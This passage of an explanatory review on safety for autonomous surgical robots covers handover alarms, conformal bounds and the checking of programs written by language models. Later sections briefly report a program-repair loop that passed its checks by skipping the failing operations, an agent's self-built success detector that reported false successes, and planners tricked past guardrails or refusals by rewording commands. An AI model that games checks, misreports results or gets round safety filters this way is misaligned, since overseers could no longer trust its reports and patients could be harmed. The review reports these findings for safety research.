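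Prinster and colleagues assume that the situations the policy faces don't shift, so their method doesn't cover a move to a new hospital. A robot's own commands also change what it sees next. To account for this, a team could treat a whole run as one action, but small differences between the two policies then multiply. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the safe one to choose each of 50 commands, it is 117 times as likely to produce the whole sequence, and a modest β would rule out most of the improvement. The safe policy must also sometimes take the actions that the new one prefers. If it never took the closer path, the team couldn't tell from its data whether that path was safe.

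## Can a controller recognise when to hand over to a human?

Every bound so far depends on conditions that a particular operation may break, such as a limit on vessel motion or a familiar mix of patients. If the robot could detect trouble early enough, it could pass control to the surgeon. *General-purpose foundation models for increased autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (Schmidgall, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the robot follow the surgeon's spoken or written instructions while its confidence stays high, and return control to the surgeon when it drops.

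The probability a network assigns to its own choice is a poor predictor of failure, for the reasons given in the first section. Many handover systems instead compare several predictions for the same scene and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

### Measuring disagreement

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train for the same task from different random starting weights. In familiar scenes, the training data push the networks towards similar answers. In unfamiliar scenes nothing does, so their answers tend to spread apart. If network i proposes moving the tip by p_i, and the average of the N proposals is p̄, the usual measure of disagreement is the variance:

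Var = (1/N) Σ ‖p_i − p̄‖².

Suppose five networks output moves of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 mm. The average is 2 mm and the variance is 0.02 mm². If they output 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 mm, the average is still 2 mm but the variance is 2 mm². The robot would receive the average as its command in both cases, and only the variance shows that the second command is doubtful.

Monte Carlo dropout gets many predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the network many times on the same input. This avoids training several networks, but every prediction comes from a network with some neurons switched off.

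Flow-matching policies turn random numbers into a movement by following a learned velocity field, which gives the direction in which to change the numbers at each stage. Like diffusion policies, they already produce varied movements, so a monitor can draw several movements from one policy and measure how much they differ.

### Several good routes can look like uncertainty

Suppose the instrument can pass a vessel 5 mm to the left or 5 mm to the right, and the demonstrations include both routes equally often. A well-trained policy will propose each about half the time. The variance is then 25 mm², and more data wouldn't reduce it. An alarm based on variance would call the surgeon even though both routes are safe.

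Averaging the proposals would be worse, because the average of left and right is straight ahead, into the vessel. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the average of several diffusion policies to control a simulated robot, so the robot could make this error if the policies split between two routes.

They recognise that uncertainty is hard to calibrate when several routes are valid, and that describing the spread of routes properly may take more samples than a robot has time to compute. If four policies each choose a side at random, all four pick the same side one time in eight. The measured uncertainty would therefore jump between very low and very high even if the scene did not change.

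Empleo and colleagues also describe paths that start far apart, which is often harmless, and converge on one point as they near the tissue, as in suturing. A single threshold on the spread for the whole motion would be either too sensitive at the start or too lax at the end.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, avoid much of this by comparing velocity fields instead of finished movements. Two policies that both go left half the time and right half the time can have identical velocity fields, even when one sample goes left and the other goes right. Under some technical conditions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' movements is

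KL = ∫ (from s = 0 to 1) [s/(1 − s)] E‖u₁(x_s) − u₂(x_s)‖² ds.

Here s runs from 0 (random numbers) to 1 (a finished movement), u₁ and u₂ are the two velocity fields, and x_s is a partly finished movement from the first policy. The method evaluates both fields at the same x_s, so it measures differences in what the policies have learned rather than chance differences between their samples.

### Networks can agree and be wrong

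A better measure of disagreement doesn't help when all the networks make the same mistake. The networks in an ensemble usually share their design and training data, so they also share the gaps in those data. If no demonstration shows a vessel hidden under fat, every network may treat the fat as safe to cut. Young's proof in the first section makes the same point in general terms.

For large policies, the networks may have even more in common. Römer and colleagues found it too expensive to train several from scratch, so they fine-tuned two copies of one pretrained model, each with the data in a different order. Both copies may therefore inherit the same errors from the original model.

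Disagreement also doesn't measure risk, because a controller can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, or fail in a familiar one if the tissue tears. As with a network's confidence, a team has to compare disagreement with real outcomes before relying on it.

### Handover while shaping soft tissue

Thompson, Koe and colleagues made that comparison in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), using a dVRK to pull pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape. Their controller takes 3D scans of the current and target shapes, plus the point where the robot grips the tissue, and outputs a change in the gripper's position and orientation. They trained five networks entirely in simulation, on 11,566 manipulations of a soft box.

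The ensemble completed all 20 familiar cases on chicken but only one of 15 unfamiliar cases. The unfamiliar cases involved poor gripping points, unusual tissue shapes or folds that required two different movements in sequence. A Monte Carlo dropout version, which made 100 predictions at each step, failed all ten familiar cases it attempted because leaving dropout on ruined the controller. The researchers therefore continued with the ensemble alone.

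In 30 trials on chicken, the variance itself barely distinguished successes from failures, but its change after the first movement did so much better. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between successful and failed trials was 0.36 for the variance in position and 3.1 for its change. For rotation, the figures were 0.51 and 4.1. Variance usually fell more sharply in trials that went on to succeed. One plausible reason the variance itself worked poorly is that a large reshaping needs a large movement, and the networks differ more on large movements even when all of them are roughly right. The change in variance instead compares each trial with its own starting point.

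Thompson and colleagues set their alarm thresholds on these 30 trials, then ran 40 new trials, half on chicken and half on beef, without adjusting the thresholds. When an alarm sounded, a person finished the task by remote control. Without handover, the robot would have failed in 21 of the 40 trials.

| Alarm signal | Failures missed (of 21) | False alarms (of 19) | Trials handed over (of 40) | Successes, including those a person finished |
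|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in position variance | 2 | 4 | 23 | 38 |
| Change in rotation variance | 2 | 8 | 27 | 38 |
| Either one | 1 | 9 | 29 | 39 |

The robot alone would have succeeded in 19 of the 40 trials (47.5%), compared with 38 (95%) when it used the position signal, but a person finished 23 of those 38. A surgeon who did every task by hand might have succeeded in all 40, so the benefit of the system is the work it saved. The robot completed 15 tasks without help, but two others failed without anyone stepping in. Thompson and colleagues say the position signal allowed autonomous work in about 79% of trials, but they count only the 19 trials the robot could have completed alone. Across all 40 trials, the figure is 37.5%.

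Two misses in 21 failures is a miss rate of 9.5%, and the exact bound from the section on test runs allows a true rate of up to about 27% at 95% confidence. A surgeon would also want to know how often the robot fails when no alarm has sounded. It failed in two of the 17 trials without an alarm, or about 12%. This figure depends on how many difficult cases the researchers included and would be lower if most cases were familiar.

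The thresholds transferred well from chicken to beef but less well to another task. In ten trials with two arms, one of which a person controlled throughout, the position signal raised seven alarms, only one of which was necessary. The rotation signal raised only the necessary alarm, although it had been the worse signal in the 40 trials with one arm. Both signals detected the only failure, but one failure is far too few to estimate a miss rate.

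The alarm also depends entirely on the change after the first movement, so it can't respond if the tissue slips out of the gripper halfway through.

### Returning control to the robot

A later method, *Agreement Volatility* (Thompson, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), allows handover in both directions. It measures how sensitive the networks' agreement is to small changes in the input. Five networks might agree about a scan but disagree if part of the tissue were half a millimetre higher, in which case their agreement deserves little trust. The measure is the gradient of the variance with respect to the points in the scan. Each point has its own gradient, so the system can also show the surgeon which part of the tissue is causing the uncertainty.

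On the dVRK, the method improved success rates and reduced reliance on human interventions by 10% compared with variance alone. Returning control also adds a risk, because the surgeon must know at every moment who is moving the instrument. A surgeon who has just corrected the grip and believes she still has control may not notice the robot's next movement in time.

### A dropped needle

Empleo and colleagues used an ensemble of diffusion policies to push a needle through a suturing phantom in a simulator. They trained the policies on about 100 demonstrations from a script that was given the exact positions of the needle and the entry point. Before each movement, a statistical test checked whether the policies' outputs differed more than they did in familiar runs. If so, the system was designed to hand control to the surgeon.

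In one test, the needle fell from the gripper at step 8, and the alarm came at step 30. At ten steps a second, the robot would have continued for 2.2 seconds without a needle. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the phantom or the robot's arm mostly hid the needle, so the images before and after the drop looked similar. The alarm they plotted used the highest disagreement among 12 runs at each step, so the alarm in a single run could have come later.

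The system responded strongly to a badly placed camera. When the phantom moved before the needle went in, disagreement often stayed low and the policies followed the entry point to its new position. This was the right response, because the training data included many positions. Disagreement rose when the phantom moved after insertion, which the training data did not include.

These tests show that the alarm can detect unfamiliar scenes, but not that a surgeon can rescue the suture, because the alarms were only displayed and the policies kept running. The researchers also added a barrier filter to keep the needle tip inside an ellipsoid around the wound, so that the robot couldn't tear the tissue by pulling the needle out. They applied it to a recorded path after the run. The simulator couldn't run the velocity controller faster than once a second, whereas a dVRK accepts at least 100 commands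 a second. The journal version, *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning Framework for Robotic Suturing* (2026), again reports tests in a simulator, and its abstract doesn't claim that the alarm or the filter controlled the robot during a run.

### Alarms for general-purpose robot policies

Researchers have developed similar alarms for vision-language-action models and other general-purpose policies, mostly on household tasks. Römer and colleagues describe two from 2025. FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues, learns how the policy internally represents camera images in successful runs and raises an alarm when the representation of a new image differs too much. SAFE, by Gu and colleagues, trains a small classifier on the policy's internal features to tell successful runs from failed ones. SAFE learns about failure directly, but it needs recordings of failed runs, which can be dangerous and expensive to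 collect on a real robot. In surgery, most of these recordings would have to come from phantoms or animal tissue.

Römer and colleagues compared their velocity-field method with FAIL-Detect's score and three other alarms, in simulation and on a real arm that stacked bowls and put a toy brick in a drawer. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures that triggered an alarm and the share of successes that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Their method averaged 72%, 8 percentage points above the next best.

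Most of that advantage came from fewer false alarms. The velocity-field method raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for FAIL-Detect's score, which often reacted to new objects that didn't affect the task. But if the 81% and the 72% balanced accuracy describe the same runs, the method caught only about 63% of failures. On the real arm, using four networks instead of two raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78%, but it also increased the extra computing time per prediction from 89 to 251 milliseconds.

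*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes another approach, FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the camera images look unfamiliar and the policy's proposed movements are also unusually varied. It caught 91% of failures. A more sensitive variant caught all of them but very often raised false alarms. FIPER's trade-off is reasonable for a household robot, but if a missed failure could mean a cut artery, a surgical team might prefer the sensitive variant, provided the surgeon could cope with the interruptions.

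### Limiting false alarms is not limiting missed failures

Many of these methods set their thresholds by conformal prediction, and it is easy to misread the resulting guarantee. It can take either of two forms:

- **False-alarm bound:** P(alarm | the run would succeed) ≤ α.
- **Missed-failure bound:** P(no alarm | the run fails) ≤ β.

A team can bound false alarms by calibrating on successful runs, and missed failures by calibrating on failed ones. One bound alone doesn't make an alarm useful, because an alarm that never sounds meets the first and one that always sounds meets the second. FIPER bounds false alarms, as does *Foresight* (2026), a method for long manipulation tasks that sets a separate threshold for each moment of a run. Römer and colleagues also calibrate only on successful runs, using 20 for each simulated task and ten for each real one. An α of 5% in any of these methods therefore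 limits false alarms and doesn't mean that the alarm catches 95% of failures.

FIPER's false-alarm bound also covers only successful runs in familiar conditions. A harmless change in the scene, such as a new instrument at the edge of the image, could raise the false-alarm rate well above α.

The bound must also cover the whole run. If an alarm has a 1% chance of sounding wrongly at each step, and the steps are independent, it will interrupt 63% of successful 100-step runs. In practice the steps are correlated, so the share could be much lower. *AEGIS* (2026) calibrates its alarm step by step. It acknowledges that this gives no clean guarantee for a whole run and reports how often the alarm actually sounded.

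Even accurate alarms can do more harm than good if handover itself causes failures. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) works out the break-even point for software agents built on language models. Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. Intervention reduces failures only if pr > (1 − p)d, which means

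p > d/(r + d).

The same arithmetic applies to surgery. Suppose a controller fails in 1% of operations, and handover rescues 80% of those but ruins 1% of the operations that would have succeeded. In 1,000 operations, it prevents eight failures and causes about ten. The better the controller becomes, the less harm a handover system can be allowed to do. (This counts all failures as equally serious. A team should give more weight to a torn artery than to a dropped needle.)

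### Warnings that leave time to act

If a detector is scored only on whether it raised an alarm during a failed run, an alarm that sounds after an instrument has cut a vessel still counts as correct. *FailureSpot* (2026), a method for vision-language-action models, therefore scores individual moments in a run and compares the time of the alarm with the time the failure began.

Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, present a method that bounds the rate of missed failures, counting a late warning as a miss. The user chooses how far in advance a warning must come and the highest acceptable rate of missed failures. The paper proves that the method stays below that rate for any policy, as long as the calibration runs and new runs are exchangeable.

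A system that warned at the start of every run would also satisfy this guarantee, so Katz and colleagues train theirs to limit false alarms. In small problems where they could calculate the lowest possible false-alarm rate, their method came close to it. They also tested it on a simulated walking humanoid and a quadcopter avoiding obstacles. When they broke exchangeability, the rate of failures without a timely warning rose fairly gradually. That is encouraging, but a change of hospital could be larger than the changes they tested.

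### Can the surgeon take over in time?

The lead time has to be at least as long as the surgeon needs to take over. The automatic system on the F-16 took control from a person and could act almost at once. In surgery, the controller hands over to the surgeon, who has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, line up the hand controls with the instruments and choose a safe movement.

Suppose the tip approaches a vessel at 2 mm per second, the monitor takes 0.5 seconds to detect a problem and the surgeon takes another 3 seconds to gain control. If the robot keeps moving until then, the tip travels 7 mm, so the problem has to begin at least 9 mm from the vessel to preserve the 2 mm margin. Much of the work near a vessel happens closer than that. If the robot instead stops by itself within 0.2 seconds of detection, the tip travels at most 1.4 mm and the required distance falls to 3.4 mm.

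But stopping may not be enough. Breathing can push tissue against a motionless instrument, a half-inserted needle can tear the wound, and bleeding continues while the surgeon assesses the situation. The team needs to decide in advance what the robot should do while it waits at each stage of the operation, such as keeping hold of a clamped vessel but easing the pull on a retracted organ. A safety filter can stay on during the wait, and Empleo and colleagues note that theirs could also work while the surgeon has control.

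The two surgical studies with the most detailed results don't establish how long a person needs to take over. Thompson, Koe and colleagues report whether the person finished the task after an alarm, but not how quickly that person gained control. In the suturing simulations, nobody took over.

A team could measure this on a phantom by raising alarms at moments the surgeon doesn't expect and timing how long she takes to make the first correct movement. The average would be misleading, because slow takeovers cause the harm. If the slowest of 59 independent takeovers lasts 4 seconds, the team can be 95% confident that at least 95% of takeovers under the same conditions will take 4 seconds or less. Each of the 59 should come from a different surgeon if the claim is about surgeons in general.

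Those conditions include how much else the surgeon is doing. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that greater autonomy could let one surgeon supervise several operations at once. If she supervises four, and each needs her attention 10% of the time, independently of the others, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the other three already needs her when an alarm sounds. False alarms make this worse, and Thompson, Koe and colleagues account for the risk that an unnecessary alarm distracts the surgeon from another patient. A 4-second takeover time measured with one robot would not apply to a surgeon supervising four.

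## What changes when the controller is generated by an AI model?

The methods described so far assume that the controller stays the same between testing and use. A generative model can write a new program for each operation or produce a new movement several times a second. The team then has to decide whether to verify the model, everything it produces, or a filter around the model.

| When the model generates | Example | What the team can verify |
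|---|---|---|
| Once, before the operation | A language model writes a program for pulling back a flap of tissue | The finished program |
| At each step of the task | A language model chooses the next step from the surgeon's instructions | A filter that checks each plan before the robot follows it |
| Several times a second | A diffusion policy samples the next short movement | A filter inside or after the sampling process |

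Verifying the model itself isn't realistic in any of these cases. It would require a proof covering every output the model could give to every request, and current verifiers can't handle networks of that size. Better training makes bad outputs rarer, but each output still needs a check.

### From a request to a checked program

A program written in advance is the easiest case, because the team can reject or repair it before the robot moves. The process usually has five steps:

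1. A language model translates the request into a formal specification.
2. A language model writes a program.
3. A compiler or model checker compares the program with the specification.
4. The program runs in a simulator.
5. The model receives any errors and rewrites the program.

Many specifications use linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (G), "next" (X) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. The instruction "don't cut the duct until both clips are on" becomes (¬cut) U (clip 1 ∧ clip 2), where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

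*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) shows how the third step works. The method breaks a program into its grammatical parts and turns each "if" or "while" into a small automaton, a diagram of states and the transitions between them. It combines these automata with a model of the surroundings in which any observation can follow any other. A model checker then explores every path through the combined model.

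Researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to write programs for a wheeled robot turning right at an intersection. The rule was G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity), which forbids a driving command immediately after the robot sees a pedestrian. One program passed model checking. Another stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. Model checking showed that a second pedestrian could arrive before the robot drove on, and the researchers reproduced the violation on the real robot.

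The proof assumes that the pedestrian detector is always right and that the robot stops immediately on command. A surgical version of the rule, G(near → X ¬advance), would need to assume that the vessel is always detected correctly and that the arm stops immediately on command. In the first section's example, however, a tip moving at 10 mm per second travelled another 2 mm before a stop command took effect.

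Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model on 100 programs that had passed. Nearly all its new driving programs then met the rules, and the probability that its programs for other robots met the rules rose by an average of 30%.

They also offer a proof that a robot can run verified programs one after another without a check of the whole sequence, provided no transition between two programs breaks a rule. A transition could break a rule if, for example, one program ends just as a vessel comes into view and the next begins by advancing. But the theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose a rule allows at most three clips on a tube, and each of two programs places two. Each program obeys the rule and so does the transition, but the two programs together place four clips. The theorem does hold for rules that concern no more than two consecutive moments, which includes all the rules they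 tested.

### A valid proof of the wrong rule

Suppose the language model translates the clipping instruction as (¬cut) U (clip 1 ∨ clip 2), where ∨ means "or". A program that cuts after placing only one clip satisfies this formula but breaks the surgeon's instruction. A model checker will correctly prove that the program satisfies the formula, and the team may then trust the program more than if nobody had checked it.

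Such errors can be common. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that control physical systems, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated written tasks into a planning language. Of the translations, 96.1% had valid grammar and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. A grammar check would have caught very few of the errors.

Newer models can do much better, at least on some tasks. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), GPT-5 wrote plans and specifications for systems with several components, and a separate tool computed the controls. The tool found a feasible control in 91.4% of cases, and in 87.9% of all cases the control also satisfied the original request. So about one in 26 controls that met the generated specification did not do what the person had asked.

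A team can ask the model to translate an instruction into a logical formula several times and compare the results. SELP, one of the methods in the survey, takes a vote among the sampled formulas. Voting doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. If two formulas differ in meaning, software can search for a run that satisfies only one of them. A surgeon who knows no logic can then reject a wrong run, such as one in which the robot cuts after the first clip.

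Another method is to compare the resulting behaviour with the request. In AutoTAMP, which the survey also describes, GPT-4 corrected its translations after comparing the planned path with the instruction. Together with corrections to the grammar, this raised success on a simulated task from 42.7% to 87.7%. *CEDAR* (2026) has a language model judge whether example runs fit the request and learns an automaton from the answers, but doesn't claim that the learned automata are certified safety specifications. Both methods use a language model as the judge, and it may misread the request again. Tumova and colleagues mention recent work on guarantees that a translation is correct, but *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) notes that many translation methods still need people to review and correct the results.

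A third option is to have people write the rules in advance. In SafeGate, which Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, a language model lists the hazards in a command and matches each one to a template that people have written. Fixed rules then authorise the command, reject it or ask for more information. An authorised command comes with a contract of three kinds of condition. In surgery, these might be:

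- **Invariant:** the tip stays at least 2 mm from the artery.
- **Guard:** both clips are on before the robot cuts.
- **Abort condition:** the robot stops if it detects bleeding.

An SMT solver checks the plan against the contract, and a monitor checks the conditions again as the robot works.

SafeGate authorised 77 of 83 safe commands in a benchmark and none of 100 unsafe ones. If the unsafe commands were a random sample, SafeGate could still authorise as many as 3% of unsafe commands. It asked for more information on only 28.3% of ambiguous commands, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o when prompted directly. The benchmark tested decisions about commands, not the programs that followed, and Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results from a real robot. The contract also leaves out any hazard the language model fails to list.

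### Repair and simulation

Generated programs often fail on the first attempt. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026) attributes many failures to requests that omit details such as units, timing and how the robot moves. A program that reads a 2 mm margin as 2 cm may run without an error message.

The type of check determines what feedback the model gets from a failure. In *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, 2025), the model writes a program in a restricted language of robot skills, and a compiler returns errors until the program passes. *LAD-VF* (2025) gives the model a score equal to the share of specifications its plan violates, so a plan that violates 3 of 15 scores 0.2. In *RoboCritics* (2026), expert-written checks test the robot's simulated or executed path for hazards such as pinch points,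 and the user approves each correction.

Repeated repair can also produce programs that pass the checks without doing the task. The survey describes a test by Inagaki and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-4 wrote scripts for a liquid-handling laboratory robot, and a simulator returned any errors to GPT-4 for repair. In one longer protocol, the final script ran without errors only because it avoided the operations that had caused them.

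A program can also succeed in simulation and fail on the robot. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a coding agent developed programs for plugging in a charger. One program was refined over ten rounds in simulation, then failed all its real trials because it couldn't grasp the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones and didn't reproduce the depth sensor's blind regions at close range. When the agent could switch between the robot and the simulator during development, its program succeeded in all 30 trials. Each approach had only one development run, so the size of the difference is uncertain, and 30 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

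Across eight tasks, the final programs succeeded in 221 of 240 real trials (92.1%) with no person or coding agent involved. This is good physical reliability, but nobody formally verified the programs, and a robot can complete a task unsafely. The survey cites a benchmark in which learned policies completed over 90% of tabletop tasks but behaved unsafely in 18 to 28% of runs.

The closest surgical example is *EndoRSI*. A coding agent combined a skill for aiming an endoscope with a skill for moving it forward. The agent's rule was to advance the endoscope once it needed little bending. The rule looked sound when the agent replayed recorded images through it, but all 16 physical attempts ended in an emergency stop. The endoscope typically lunged forward within 0.15 seconds. Replaying recordings couldn't reveal this, because the commands in a replay don't change what the camera sees next.

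The agent then developed a learned controller and revised it after each set of physical trials. The first version succeeded in 2 of 21 insertion attempts, and the fourth succeeded in 17 of 21. In a later test on three specimens of pig tissue, the fourth version succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts, while human operators succeeded in all 21.

### Picking the best of 100 programs

Language models can write programs easily, so a team might generate 100 and keep the one with the best test record. That record is much weaker evidence than it would be for a program chosen before testing.

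If a team chooses one program before testing and runs it 300 times without a failure, it can claim a failure rate below 1.0% with 95% confidence. But suppose the team runs each of 100 programs 300 times, and every program has a true failure rate of 1%. Each program has a 4.9% chance of completing its runs without a failure. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%.

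A union bound corrects for this by dividing the 5% chance of error among the 100 candidates, which leaves 0.05% for each. The bound on the chosen program's failure rate becomes

1 − 0.0005^(1/300) = 2.5%.

To claim a 1% bound after choosing from 100 candidates, the team would need 757 clean runs of the chosen program. Picking a program, freezing it and running it 300 more times is usually less work. If all the new runs are clean, the 1.0% bound applies again, because those runs played no part in the choice. If the program fails and the team moves on to the next best, the team has to correct for the extra attempt.

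Letting the model repair its programs makes the problem worse. If the model rewrites a program after seeing its failures, and the team tests each version on the same simulated scenes, the program may come to fit those scenes. Correcting for 100 candidates isn't enough, because the model could have written a different program in response to every possible set of results. The team needs to test the final version on new scenes, as *ACE-CaP-0* does in its 30 trials of each frozen program.

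New runs don't help if the system that labels them is wrong. The survey describes a coding agent that built its own success detector from 16 practice attempts at a simulated task. The detector then reported 699 successes, 91% of which were false. A person or an independent measurement therefore has to confirm at least some of the results.

### Planners that ask for help

A language model can also make decisions while the robot works, which can help when something goes wrong. In one simulated test in the survey, a model that could rewrite its program during a task succeeded 35.1% of the time, compared with 3.5% when it wrote the program only once. However, a proof about the first program doesn't cover the rewritten one, and a team can't inspect every plan the model might make before the operation begins.

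Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced KnowNo in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). It was the first method to use conformal prediction to decide when such a planner should ask a person. The language model lists four possible next steps, and the method adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option.

Ren and colleagues calibrate these probabilities on examples for which they know the right step. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right step. With 400 examples and a 5% error rate, ordinary conformal prediction would use the 381st smallest score as its bound. They want 99% confidence in the bound from their particular calibration set, which requires the 390th smallest. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. It acts if only one option is left and otherwise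 asks for help.

Suppose a surgeon says "clip that one" when two tubes are in view. If the model scores the duct at 0.62 and the artery at 0.31, both remain possible targets, and the robot asks which tube she means. If it scores the duct at 0.93 and the artery at 0.04, the robot clips the duct without asking.

For a task with several steps, the method scores each example by the lowest probability the model assigned to a correct step. This is similar to scoring a run by its largest error. The resulting guarantee covers the whole task, even though each step affects the next.

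The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the calibration examples, that the person always answers correctly, and that the robot carries out the chosen step properly. The 95% is an average over all tasks, including those in which the robot asked for help. If the robot asks for help in 80% of single-step tasks, all the errors could fall in the other 20%, so up to a quarter of the steps it takes alone could be wrong.

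KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. Later methods are designed to reduce unnecessary questions by improving the probabilities. *LBAP* (2024) adds an estimate of whether each step is feasible in the current scene, and *Introspective Planning* (2024) is meant to match the robot's uncertainty to the ambiguity of the task.

A filter can also check each plan against safety rules. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, a filter that converts rules in temporal logic into automata. An automaton reads the plan action by action and accepts or rejects it. The check is simple because a plan is a single sequence, whereas a program may have many branches.

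RoboGuard's results depend heavily on the test. According to the survey, it reduced the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3% when attackers tried to trick the planner. On another benchmark, one type of deception still succeeded 94.44% of the time. In Obi and colleagues' benchmark, RoboGuard authorised 39 of the 100 unsafe commands. A filter can enforce its rules perfectly and still miss hazards that the rules don't describe.

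The planner's own refusals are even less dependable. The survey cites a test in which seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions when asked in text, but only 25% when writing programs and 18 to 19% when directly commanding the arm's position or joints.

### Putting constraints inside a diffusion model

A diffusion policy starts with a random path and removes noise from it in steps. A safety filter could correct a command after the policy has finished, but the change may leave the robot in a position from which the rest of the path no longer makes sense.

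In SafeDiffuser, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) correct the whole path while the model is still generating it. (The work appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.) Let x_k be the planned position at moment k, and let b(x_k) be its margin from the no-go zone. At each denoising step, the diffusion model proposes a change v_k to each position. A quadratic program then finds the closest permitted changes u_k:

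minimise Σ ‖u_k − v_k‖² subject to ∇b(x_k) · u_k + γb(x_k) ≥ 0 for every k.

This resembles the control barrier condition in the section on safety filters, but time here means progress through denoising, before the robot moves. The path starts as noise, so some positions will be inside the no-go zone, where b is negative, and the constraint pushes them out. If each step has to remove at least 20% of the violation, a position 1 mm inside the zone will be at most 0.8 mm inside after one step and about 0.01 mm inside after 20. A small extra margin covers the remaining violation.

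The constraint can trap parts of the path, because a position that has left the no-go zone can't go back in. If half the positions end up to the left of a vessel and half to the right, they can't cross it to form a sensible path. Xiao and colleagues therefore offer two variants that loosen the constraint early in denoising and tighten it towards the end.

The guarantee covers only the planned positions. Suppose a vessel has a radius of 1 mm and two consecutive positions are 3 mm apart, each exactly 2 mm from the vessel wall. The straight line between them passes within 1.6 mm of the wall. The quadratic program can also move each position in any direction and contains no equations for the arm, so the arm may be unable to make a turn in the plan, or may overshoot it. Xiao and colleagues suggest a lower-level controller with ordinary barrier functions to keep the robot safe between planned positions,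 so the robot still needs a conventional safety filter.

Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *D-SafeMPC*, use a model predictive controller after each denoising step to adjust the path to one that the robot can follow. They found that making this correction only at the end can fail, because the diffusion model's path may be too poor a starting point for the controller to find a safe solution. Their method improved safety and success rates in four simulated settings with a robot arm, three of which had moving obstacles, and they also ran it on a real arm.

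In surgery, either method would have to use the vessel's future position. If the vessel can move at up to 5 mm per second, the last position in a one-second plan needs an extra 5 mm of clearance, more than twice the original 2 mm margin. A plan that covers 0.1 seconds needs only an extra 0.5 mm, but the robot then has to sample a new path ten times a second, solving a quadratic program or running a predictive controller at every denoising step.

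## How have proofs and safety filters worked on surgical robots?

Surgeons already use a simple safety filter called a virtual fixture, a software boundary that restricts where an instrument may go. On the MAKO system for bone surgery, which Yip and Das describe, the surgeon moves the milling tool by hand, and the robot arm resists when the tool reaches the edge of the planned cut. A virtual fixture can also guide a tool. *Collaborative Drill Alignment in Surgical Robotics* (2025) describes one that holds a drill to its planned axis while the surgeon controls how far it advances.

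With both fixtures, the surgeon is the unproven controller, so a safety proof has to hold whatever the surgeon does. Such proofs are rare. According to *Towards Safe Robotic Surgical Systems*, a paper on beating-heart surgery, this is because surgical systems are too complex for most formal methods.

### A flaw where two walls meet

Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, analysed a robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool, and the robot converts the force of the surgeon's hand into a velocity. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out the permitted volume with flat virtual walls. Each wall has a slow zone of width D beside it. When the tool's tip is inside this zone, at distance d from the wall, the algorithm multiplies the tip's speed towards the wall by d/D and leaves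 its speed along the wall unchanged. An earlier version, which the developers had tried on a cadaver, slowed the tool near a wall in every direction, including away from the wall.

The computer's delay can make this design fail. The robot takes up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond, and a tool moving at 100 mm/s covers 1.8 mm in that time. If the slow zone is narrower than that, the tool can cross it before the algorithm reacts. Kouskoulas and colleagues therefore made the algorithm predict the tool's path over the next step and slow the tool in advance.

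They also found a flaw where two walls meet at an acute angle. The algorithm corrects the velocity for one wall and then the next, so the second correction can undo the first. Suppose a floor and a sloping ceiling meet at 30°. The tip is touching the ceiling, and the surgeon pushes it horizontally into the corner at 10 mm/s. The algorithm handles the floor first and changes nothing, because the push isn't downward. It then removes the 5 mm/s that points into the ceiling, so the tip slides along the ceiling and moves down towards the floor at 4.3 mm/s. This repeats at every step until the tip slips out through the corner. Reversing the order doesn't help, because close to the floor the second correction would leave the tip moving into the ceiling at nearly 4 mm/s.

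The developers knew that the calculation behaved irregularly at acute angles but weren't sure whether this mattered in practice. The attempt to prove the algorithm safe produced a counterexample, which showed that it did.

The redesigned algorithm multiplies the whole velocity by a single factor between 0 and 1. It calculates a factor for each wall and uses the smallest. Slowing the tool doesn't change its direction, so a correction for one wall can't push the tip through another. The disadvantage is that a tool touching a wall stops completely if the surgeon pushes even slightly into it, whereas the old algorithm let it slide along. (A quadratic program, as in the section on safety filters, avoids the flaw differently, by imposing all the constraints at once.)

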